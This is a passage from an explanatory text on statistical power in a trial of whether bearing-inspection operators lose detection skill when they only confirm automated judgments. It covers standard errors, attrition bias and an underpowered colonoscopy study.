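With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, one operator's d′ has a standard error of about 0.25 at the level in the earlier example. This is precise enough to distinguish an operator who catches 50% of failing bearings from one who catches 90%, because their d′ differs by 1.28. It is poor for tracking one person, because a change between two tests has a standard error of about 0.35. An operator's d′ would have to fall by about 0.7, equivalent to going from catching 50% of failing bearings to catching about 25%, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

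Averaging over a group helps. With 20 operators in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups' average changes is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4 \times 0.25^2}{20}} \approx 0.11$$

The 4 comes from the four average scores being compared, one before and one after for each group. A real difference has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.3, to have an 80% chance of being detected. If one group still caught 50% of failing bearings after a year, the other would have to be down to about 38%.

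Suppose operators who only click to confirm lose 10% of their trained skill each quarter, while those who decide first lose none. After a year, the first group would have lost a third of its trained skill, and its d′ would have fallen from 1.645 to about 1.36. The trial would have only about a 70% chance of detecting this loss.

These figures are also a best case because they hold only if everyone in a group changes by the same amount. If individual changes varied with a standard deviation of 0.3, the smallest detectable difference would rise to about 0.4. Assigning whole shift crews to the same group, so that colleagues don't share what they learn across groups, would probably raise it further.

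Adding sound cases is an efficient way to make the test more precise, because at a low false-alarm rate most of the uncertainty comes from them. With 400 sound cases instead of 100, the standard error of one score falls from 0.25 to 0.16, and the trial could detect a difference of about 0.2. But an operator who spent two minutes on each case would need nearly 17 hours to finish. Adding operators instead avoids lengthening the test, and with 80 in each group the trial could detect a difference of about 0.16.

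If a fifth of the operators leave during the year, the plants would need to recruit 25 for each group to have 20 finish. Trattner cautions that comparing only those who finish can undo the benefit of random assignment. Struggling operators may be the first to leave, and a group that lost its weakest members would appear to have kept its skill.

Planning errors can also leave a study too small. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies per phase for each group of doctors to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in polyp detection from 30% to 35%. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives about 1,370. With 688, the chance is only about 50%. The study included more than 1,000 per phase for the experienced doctors, which raises the chance to about 70%, but fewer than 688 in every phase for the less experienced ones.

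Showing by Trattner's standard that two arrangements preserve skill equally well would be harder still. With 20 operators in each group, the 90% confidence interval for the difference extends about 0.18 either side of the estimate. If the plants ignored differences of up to 0.2, they could establish equivalence only if the two groups' results were almost identical. A plant that wanted to replace a slow decide-first rule with a few hours of monthly practice would need a much larger trial to show that the change did not reduce its operators' skill.
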